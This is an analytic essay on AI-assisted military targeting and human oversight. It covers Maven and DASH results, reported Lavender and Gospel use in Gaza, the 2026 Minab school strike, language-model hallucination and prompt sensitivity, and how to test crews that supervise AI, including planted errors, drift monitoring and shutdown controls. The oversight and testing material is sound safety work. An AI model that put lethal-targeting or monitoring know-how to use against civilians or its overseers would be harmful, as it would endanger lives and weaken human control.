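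Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and the models have probably improved since. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting still finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

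### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most quoted claim for Maven comes from Probasco's study. She writes that in exercises, the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell.

Probasco based this on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on watching one development exercise. She was studying how the Army managed to build the software, so she gives no error rates. The 2003 cell also worked in a war, against people who were hiding, whereas Scarlet Dragon ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. The comparison is good evidence that software can replace much clerical work, such as fetching images, retyping coordinates and chasing approvals,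 but it is hardly evidence that 20 people can judge targets as carefully as 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target, which would give each person in a cell of 20 an average of about 72 seconds per decision.

The US Air Force compared people and machines more directly in its 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six company teams and one military team built planning tools, and air battle managers worked with and without the tools. In DASH 2, the task was to match a weapon to a target. DASH 3 required fuller plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes.

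| | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, time | about 8 seconds | about 16 minutes |
| DASH 2, number of plans | 10 | 3 |
| DASH 3, time | under 1 minute | about 19 minutes |
| DASH 3, valid plans | 97% (best tool) | 48% |

Major General Robert Claude gave the DASH 2 figures to The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One kind of mistake was proposing a weapon with an infrared seeker when the target was under cloud. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the machines were as accurate as people. It also says that 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that one adjustment would have raised this to over 90 per cent.

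The DASH 3 figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* look much better, but they compare the best machine with typical people. Henley does not give results for the weaker tools, the number of plans tested or the standard for "valid". The simulation also could not fully handle weather, which had caused the machines' errors in DASH 2, so staff introduced its effects by hand. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. One lieutenant who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", which she found a useful start.

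Both comparisons also leave out the time it takes to check the machine's plans. If an operator spends 90 seconds on each of ten plans, checking takes 15 minutes and uses up nearly all the time saved. Two of the DASH 2 companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, 90 of those 300 would be invalid. Nobody will read 300 plans, so the software's ranking would determine which few a person sees. The people checking would be the same sort of operators whose own plans were valid less than half the time, although spotting a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one.

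### Lavender and the Gospel

None of these trials involved a real enemy or real civilians. The first detailed reports of AI target selection in a large war concern Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published two investigations in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relying mainly on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to be militants.

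The Israeli military had itself written publicly about using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the system generated about 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

The case of Lavender is disputed. According to Abraham's six sources, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army relied on it widely after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

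According to the sources, the people wrongly marked included police officers, militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking that a target is male is quick and catches some errors, but most of these people would pass, so spending longer on the same check would have achieved little.

Israel's military denied much of this. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The two sides may partly be describing the same software, since a database that combines many signs of membership and sorts people by the result can work as a classifier. But they disagree about how carefully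 officers checked targets, and no outsider has been able to compare the system's records with the strikes. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on such weapons, treats the reviews of "mere seconds" as established, which is a stronger claim than anonymous testimony can support.

### A thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM) said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association reports that it struck more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's count was about three times that average, so planners had probably prepared many of those targets beforehand.

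Maven reportedly ran Claude during the campaign. Claude is a large language model, software trained to produce text by predicting what comes next. Its maker, the American company Anthropic, had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use shortly before the strikes began. Accounts of Claude's role differ considerably. Military Times says it ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps Maven and other software pick out points of interest.

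These jobs are very different to supervise. A reviewer can compare a model's summary with the original reports, but to check a ranking of targets, the reviewer would have to know what the model ranked lower and why. According to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI helped staff get through huge amounts of information and that people kept the final say over what to attack and when. His statement may well be true under any of the three descriptions.

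### The school at Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the base.

A wall had separated the school from the base years earlier, by 2016. Satellite images show that builders also added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were pink and blue. The school also had its own website.

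American intelligence records still listed the building as part of the base. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 CENTCOM staff drew up coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data and reportedly did not compare the data with recent images.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of this comes from officials who spoke anonymously. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) noted that this contradicted President Trump's claims. The findings reached CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. The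 Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials plan to withhold the report until at least after the November elections. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times carried, that the investigation was continuing.

The sources agree that the data was old but disagree about what the software contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who said that people had fed Maven stale information. Bloomberg's sources among the investigators, whose account is summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, gave AI a larger part. They said some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The sources also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault that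 left less time to finalise the targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This is hard to reconcile with staff waiting for Maven to warn them. The warnings may have appeared in a different program, or on so many old records that staff stopped reading them while still assuming that a serious conflict would produce a stronger alarm. The remedies for missing and excessive warnings are nearly opposite. If there was no warning, the software needs to check more, but if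 there were too many, it needs fewer and better ones, and staff need the time and authority to act on them.

The same mistake is possible without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Officials had picked the wrong building, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese embassy at an old address. At Minab, AI may have added speed, a much longer target list, and the belief that a machine had already checked for problems. That belief makes errors of omission, one of the two forms of automation bias, more likely.

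Counts of the dead range from 157, according to a UN fact-finding mission, to 182, according to Iranian state media. OPB reported at least 165 and The Intercept at least 175. The number of children killed is even less certain. Bloomberg reported at least 123, and Iranian state media reported 168. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, had earlier given 168 as the minimum for all the dead. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

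Nobody has said publicly who approved the target, how long they looked at it or what their screen showed. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But "recommended" could mean that a model picked out the building or that Maven passed along an entry people had made years before. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would explain little if the person had the same wrong record as everyone else.

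### One wrong record, many targets

Separate human slips tend to average out over a long list, but one fault in shared software or data does not. Suppose that two ways of building a list of 1,000 targets each produce 20 wrong ones on average. In the first, the mistakes are unrelated, and nearly every list has between 10 and 30. In the second, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a database fault leads the military to attack 200 wrong buildings, and otherwise there are no mistakes. After five clean campaigns, a commander would have little idea which kind of list they were using.

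Shared faults have one advantage if someone finds the first wrong entry before the strikes. A search can then list every other record with the same history, such as all compounds that have since been divided. No such search exists for the separate mistakes of 20 tired analysts.

Old records may be wrong with no visible sign. If half a per cent of military buildings change use each year, about 5 per cent of records that have not been updated for ten years will be wrong. A detection score will not reveal these errors, because it measures how well an image matches a label. A model could correctly label a structure "two-storey building" with a very high score, even though the navy has left the compound around it.

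Language models add a different error, called hallucination, in which they produce fluent text that the source material doesn't support. A summary might state that an intercepted call came from a certain house when no such call exists. A reviewer can catch this by opening the source, but that check doesn't catch errors that come from stale data. If a model had written that the Minab building belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, a reviewer who opened the source would have found the same claim in the database. A legal justification based on that record would have seemed as sound as one based on current data.

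Organisers saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but they have not said how many outputs they checked. If they checked 300 and found no errors, a standard statistical rule suggests the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, or about 10 false statements over 1,000 targets.

Learned models can also change their output when the input barely changes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make image classifiers mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. An enemy could try to exploit this, but ordinary weather may be enough to cause errors. Probasco reports that soldiers testing Maven noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. They had a 90-day cycle of exercises and updates in which to do this, but a planning staff would not have that much time on the first night of a war.

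Rewording a question can change the advice a language model gives. In 2024 Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth presented five models with a simulated military crisis and asked for free-text advice. The models often recommended very different actions when asked the same question again. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could shift the advice more than the models' randomness did. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. A staff could test for this by asking the same question in five ways. If the answers differ, an officer knows not to rely on any of them. Matching answers may still be wrong, because all five could be based on the same faulty record.

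AI also makes strikes harder to investigate. After an American drone strike killed civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed, according to the War on the Rocks article. They cannot question a language model in the same way. If they run it again months later, the company may have updated the model, the database will have changed, and the model's randomness may produce a different answer. They would need a saved copy of the exact question, the data, the model version, the output and the screen the officer saw. Such records may not exist. When asked about reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir. Without knowing which strikes used AI, nobody can work out whether such tools make mistakes more or less often than people do.

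### Using the software to find reasons to stop

There is a good case that these tools could protect civilians. Probasco writes that the manual process Maven replaced also had many chances for error, and a digital request removes at least some of them, such as mistyped coordinates. At Minab, nearly all the evidence that the building was a school was public. Semafor points out that a human reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the record without comparing new satellite pictures with old ones. Computers are good at such comparisons, which are tedious for a person with a thousand targets to review.

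Several targeting experts favour automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Straits Times article on the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine. The War on the Rocks article proposes an AI "red team" that argues against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Since Minab, Palantir has built tools that search intelligence again for anything that would disqualify a target, a source told Bloomberg.

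A tool that flags doubtful targets for staff to review could bring a large improvement for little work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets rest on stale records, and that the tool flags 8 of them along with 5 per cent of the sound ones. Staff would then have about 58 targets to review. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 19 hours, compared with 333 hours to review all 1,000. The tool would still miss two stale targets, and a language model used to raise objections might make some up.

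The evidence so far is weaker than the argument. No military has published a comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without such tools, and the known results from DASH and Scarlet Dragon concern speed, staffing and whether plans were valid. The checker would also need sources that the first program did not use, because a second model reading the same database would have approved the school as a target.

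The 58 flags help only if someone acts on them, and CNN's sources say people ignored the warnings they had before Minab. A commander could require that a flagged target stay off the list until a named person has cleared it. That would delay about 50 sound targets, mostly by a few hours, which would usually do little harm when the target is a building.

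## How can crews be trained and human oversight be tested?

A commander can keep flagged targets off the strike list until a person clears them, but may not know whether that person would notice that a target is a school. To find out, testers have to run people and software together, include wrong targets among the right ones, and count how many wrong ones the person clears. This is harder than testing the parts separately, with the weapon on a range, the software on stored data and the crew in a qualification exercise.

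Suppose software labels 1,000 tracks and gets 950 right, while officers who label the same tracks without help get 90 per cent right. If the officers judge the software's 50 wrong labels as well as they judge tracks on their own, they catch 45 of them. If they approve whatever the software proposes, they catch none. Testing the software and the officers separately would give the same results in both cases.

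Wojton, Vickers and colleagues make the same point in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), a briefing for military testers. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. Their framework sorts measures into capability (what the people and machines can do before the test), interaction (how they coordinate during it) and performance (what results). They add that mission outcomes alone are not enough. For example, a crew that spares an airliner because it noticed the aircraft was mislabelled gets the same result as a crew that was too slow to fire.

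Under the framework, a machine counts as a teammate only if it pursues the same goal as the person, affects the situation and coordinates its actions. According to the briefing, existing tests work well for tools. That seems to overrate the tests, because Aegis in 1988 would probably count as a tool under this definition, yet its sea trials gave little evidence of how a crew would respond to an airliner.

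Field conditions also matter. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, particularly those of the US Air Force, describes software that detected an eye disease about as accurately as specialists in controlled tests. The software proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, and researchers learned why only by going there.

### A watch with errors planted in it

In 2004 General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked how to make a Patriot crew vigilant at the right moment. Hawley quotes him describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A trial that packs ten attacks into an hour doesn't test whether a crew can respond to an attack after a long quiet period.

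A better trial would seat a ship's crew at its usual consoles, disconnected from the launchers, for ordinary four-hour watches. The screens would show recorded traffic from a real patrol, and on many watches nothing unusual would happen. On others, the testers would plant one machine error at a random time, such as a hostile label on a climbing airliner or no warning of a real missile. They would also include real attacks that the software labels correctly, so that a crew that always doubted the software would make mistakes too.

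On some watches, the data link would drop out or the identification equipment would stop receiving replies, without announcement. The testers would record how long the crew took to notice and whether, before then, it treated the missing replies as evidence of an enemy, as the *Gettysburg* crew could have done.

Before the trial, independent officers with plenty of time should check that the screens show enough evidence to expose each planted error. If they miss an error, testers should keep it in the trial but count it separately, because crews could not have caught it by being more vigilant. Some crews should also face the same events without the software's recommendations. Otherwise testers can't tell whether the software made the crews' decisions better or worse.

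| Measure | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of planted errors stopped before the deadline | A crew that rejects everything gets a perfect score |
| Correct advice rejected | Share of sound recommendations refused or left too late | Few real attacks in the trial make the figure imprecise |
| Time to intervene | From the first contrary evidence on screen to the crew's action | A good average can hide a few fatal delays |
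| Workload | A questionnaire after the watch, or a small side task during it | Bored crews also report a low workload |
| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask about the tracks | Each freeze wakes the crew up |

The first two measures need to be read together. Suppose one crew catches 90 per cent of the errors but rejects 30 per cent of the correct advice, while another catches 70 per cent and rejects 7 per cent. Psychologists separate the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general readiness to object with a measure called sensitivity:

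d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The suspicious crew scores 1.8 and the other 2.0. The suspicious crew therefore catches more errors only because it objects more often, and it is slightly worse at telling which advice is wrong. Better displays or training might improve that skill, but telling the crew to be more sceptical would not.

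### Tracing one order round the loop

Testers can't plant every possible error, so they need a way to find the important ones. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw the control loop, showing who gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how giving it, withholding it or mistiming it could cause harm.

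The order that led a Patriot battery in Iraq to shoot down an American F-18, "Bring your launchers to ready," makes a good example.

| How the order can be unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A real missile arrives while the launchers are on standby |
| Someone gives it in the wrong conditions | A battery in automatic mode holds a false missile track and fires at once |
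| It comes too early or too late | The launchers become ready before the battery has left automatic mode |
| It stays in force too long | The launchers are still ready when the next false track appears |

The second row describes the accident. The next step in STPA is to work out why a sensible person would give the order in those conditions. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An analyst would therefore check whether the director's screen showed each battery's mode, and whether anything indicated that this order would complete a launch.

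The analyst derives requirements from these causes. For example, an order to get ready must never be enough to fire a missile, and the screen must show what an order will do before anyone sends it. Testers can also use the causes to design a trial in which they plant a false missile track while the launchers are on standby and see what the director orders. Testing the launcher alone would have found nothing wrong, because it fired in accordance with its rules.

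The analysis is easy here because the outcome is already known. Before an accident, it depends on the analysts' imagination, and it gives no probabilities. There is some evidence, though, that it works in advance. According to Leveson, analysts in an early application to the US missile defence system found so many ways it could launch by accident that deployment was delayed six months for repairs.

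### How many errors does a crew have to catch?

Suppose a crew faces 59 planted errors and catches them all. If its true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, which is just under 5 per cent. The testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. In general, the number of trials n needed to rule out a miss rate p comes from

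(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

With one planted error per four-hour watch, 59 trials take 236 hours and 299 take almost 1,200 hours, or about 50 days round the clock. Testers will be tempted to plant errors more often, but that would make the watch less realistic.

Good crews will also often fail this test. A crew that misses only 2 per cent of errors has about a 70 per cent chance of missing at least one in 59. Testers should decide beforehand how many trials they will run and how many misses they will accept. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

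The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but ten trials with one crew are not, because the same people bring the same habits to each. If results within a crew correlate at 0.2, a standard rough correction divides the number of trials by 2.8. Fifty-nine trials without a miss from six crews then count as about 21 independent trials, which is enough to rule out only miss rates above 13 per cent. To match 59 independent trials, the testers would need about 17 crews with ten trials each, and giving the original six crews more trials would help much less than adding crews.

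A test in which the crew misses no errors is also evidence only about the kinds of error it included. For example, a crew that catches 299 wrong labels on airliners might still fail to notice that a database record is out of date.

### Crews that know it is a test

A crew that expects planted errors will look for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. A trial in which the software is wrong half the time could therefore make a crew look several times more reliable than it would be on patrol.

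Airports test screeners by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage during normal work, so screeners never know when they are being tested. A headquarters could similarly add fake entries to its target list, provided that a lock keeps them from ever reaching a firing unit. An air defence unit should not do this on a live system, since an F-18 pilot died after a false track appeared on one.

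Testers can reduce the problem on a simulator by telling crews that errors may occur at some point in the year, but not when. Testers can also compare a crew's behaviour during the trial with its behaviour on ordinary watches. If the crew opens the raw data for every third track during the trial but for every twentieth on an ordinary watch, its score probably doesn't apply to ordinary watches. This check needs only the console's records and would make many published trial results easier to interpret.

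### What military studies of trust have measured

Much military research measures trust and teamwork rather than how many errors people catch. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, studied a simulation of Wingman, an armed robotic vehicle that a crew operates from another vehicle. The final data came from 12 pairs of cadets at West Point. One cadet in each pair drove the robot and the other aimed and fired its weapon. A retired master gunner on the research team played the commander.

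After about five minutes of training, each pair completed five engagements in which targets stayed visible for 100 seconds, then five in which they stayed visible for the Army's standard 50 seconds. The average score was 61 in the slower engagements and 65 in the standard ones, where 70 is a pass. The difference was not statistically significant, but every pair did the slower engagements first, so practice may have made up for the shorter time.

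Schaefer and colleagues measured trust through questionnaires, gunnery results, voice recordings, facial expressions and wristbands that recorded pulse and sweating. They report that pairs who hit targets faster trusted the automated weapon more, with a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust. They call the correlation significant but give a p-value of 0.060, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. A correlation of that size in 12 pairs should give a p-value of about 0.03, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

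They also trained software to tell from the wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It used only the gunner's wrist movement in one direction, so it may have detected the gunner's hand working the controls rather than anything related to trust.

The study's main conclusion, that no single measure captures trust, is reasonable. But the study doesn't mention any deliberately planted machine errors, so nobody can tell whether the cadets' trust was justified. A pair that trusts the weapon more after a few quick hits may have learned how reliable it is, or may just have had easy conditions. The optimistic comparison with the six months gunnery crews normally train is also weak, because an expert told the cadets when to fire.

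DARPA took a more direct approach in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In a 2020 simulator contest, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. Researchers then tested whether pilots would leave the flying to an AI and attend to the wider battle. They put pilots in the back seat of a small jet with sensors that recorded their physical reactions. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands, so to the person in the back the AI seemed to be flying.

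In 2022 and 2023 AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, and in the last month of those tests it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. Even if none of the 21 flights in the whole series had needed a takeover, one could still be needed on up to about 13 per cent of flights. The engineers also changed over 100,000 lines of software during the series, so the flights did not all test the same system. A test pilot whose only job is to watch for trouble on a short flight is also much better placed to intervene than an officer in the fourth hour of a quiet watch.

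### Drills and hard cases

Drills teach a crew to carry out a known procedure quickly, such as checking a track's identity, reporting it and firing. Crews need that speed, especially when they have only 6 seconds to decide. But the right response in a drill is always the same, so a crew can pass without judging whether the software is right. Hawley writes that drill-based training makes people brittle in the same way as the software. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army's own inquiry also criticised the "rote drills" in Patriot training before 2003.

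Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system. An instructor might present a fast, low track that the software classifies as a missile, with a friendly identification reply received 40 seconds ago and a data link that has just recovered. The crew must then say what it believes, what would change its mind and what it can still check in the time left. The software should be right in some of these cases, or the crew will learn to distrust it.

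In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. They still did not check everything they should have, so seeing a few failures in training reduced complacency but did not remove it.

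In 1992 the psychologists Richard Schmidt and Robert Bjork reviewed evidence that varied, difficult practice often lowers people's scores during training but improves how well they remember and adapt a skill later. A unit that judges its instructors by the number of crews certified each month therefore has a reason to prefer drills over such practice.

Crews lose skills they don't practise. Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed 53 articles in 1998 and found that after more than a year without using a skill, the average person performed worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones, so an officer may still be able to operate the controls but have lost the judgement about when to use them. Simulators can slow the loss, but Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are also the hardest to simulate.

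Crew membership also changes over time. Hawley reports that the Army moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become fully proficient. Suppose a crew has five members who each serve 18 months, with evenly spaced start dates. One leaves about every 16 weeks, so a year after a trial only one or two of the members who took part remain. A trial of crews fresh from training therefore overstates what the fleet can do. Testers should include crews that trained six months ago and have since replaced a member or two.

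### When the software changes

An update can invalidate a trial result even if it makes the software more accurate. A crew learns when the software tends to go wrong, and the update may replace those errors with different ones. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that people could perform worse after an update to a more accurate version, because it made mistakes where they had learned to trust it.

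Repeating 299 trials after every monthly update is impractical. A less demanding method is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded data and list every case in which their output differs. If 40 of 10,000 tracks get a new label, crews can practise on those 40 and face similar ones in a short trial. A change to the display or the timing of warnings needs a crew trial even when no label changes, because replaying recorded data doesn't test how people react.

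Performance can also change when nobody touches the software, which engineers call drift. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in a desert may fail in a forest. In 2022 the National Academies found that the Defense Department had no system for regularly checking its AI for drift or for telling operators how well a model suited the problem they faced. The Academies recommended a permanent AI maintenance workforce, like the one that looks after aircraft, and a store of incident reports from users.

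Weapons that keep learning in the field are the hardest case. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a 2026 commentary, argues that certification means less the more such a weapon changes after testing. An enemy could also use decoys to corrupt what it learns. The commentary recommends limits on where these weapons operate, constant monitoring and a reliable way to switch them off. It describes autonomous drones in Ukraine but notes that none of them was learning from the battlefield. For now, a military can avoid most of the problem by collecting data in the field, retraining the weapon at home and testing each new version before releasing it.

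### What the auditors found in 2026

The National Academies listed three gaps in the design and testing of human-AI teams. Developers often ignored established practice for fitting systems to people, they seldom studied the setting where people would use the system, and researchers had done little work on how teams perform at the limits of what the AI can do. The National Academies called for methods to test teams at and beyond those limits, research on time pressure and acceptable uncertainty, and development teams that combine computer scientists with human factors specialists and systems engineers.

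Progress since then has been uneven. The Air Force's DASH experiments and the West Point aircraft test both had military personnel work with software and recorded how often the personnel or the software were right. But the 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues still lists the need for benchmarks that work at scale among the field's main challenges.

The Pentagon's testing policy has also lagged behind the practice of leading companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the two and found that the rules for most major weapons largely left out repeated testing and continuous user feedback, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations. It rejected only one, which would have required the Navy to include continuing user input in its test plans. The Navy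 replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators.

On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own six principles for responsible AI, which include monitoring systems in use. The auditors surveyed officials about ten projects, out of more than 300, that do such things as identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives some of the answers:

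- Six of the ten had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use.

Most of the ten had at least begun to apply the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The six that had identified risks may be better prepared than the other four, because a team that has found no risks may not have looked. The answers can't be generalized to all 300 projects, since ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten as selected cases. The three answers about monitoring are still the most worrying, because without monitoring nobody may notice that drift or an update has made a test result invalid.

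The Pentagon office responsible for this work had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department reported problems in that period that more cooperation could have eased. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

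Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. His complaint about committees is fair, but crew trials can be quick. If 17 crews each stood one four-hour watch a day, each would finish ten watches in ten days, although finding the crews and enough simulators would take longer.

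## What do military rules require of the person, and is it the right requirement?

A crew trial can show that people catch 70 per cent of a machine's errors, but testers need a rule to judge whether that is enough. The main military rules set no minimum figure. They require human judgment, oversight or control, usually qualified by a word such as "appropriate" that does not specify how much is needed.

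### Directive 3000.09

The best-known rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

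The directive therefore doesn't demand a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and helped write up the aircraft experiments described earlier, said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe how American forces have behaved so far, but the directive would allow them to take the operator out of the loop.

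Most autonomous weapons do need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

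Autonomous weapons that are exempt from senior review may attack only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. But an aircraft seems to count as equipment even with a pilot in it, so the ship in the midnight example could have fired at the two friendly jets under this exemption.

Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will. Patriot in 2003 would probably have failed this requirement, because an order to get ready also launched a missile.

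The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* was stricter about lost communications than the 2023 version. If an uncrewed vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon lost contact with its operator, the weapon was not to choose new targets. The corresponding clause in the 2023 version rules out only modes in which the designers intend the weapon to be autonomous. This is harder to test, because a tester can cut the radio link and watch what the weapon does but can't observe what its designers intended.

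The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the need is urgent. Under the 2012 rules, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of such weapons.

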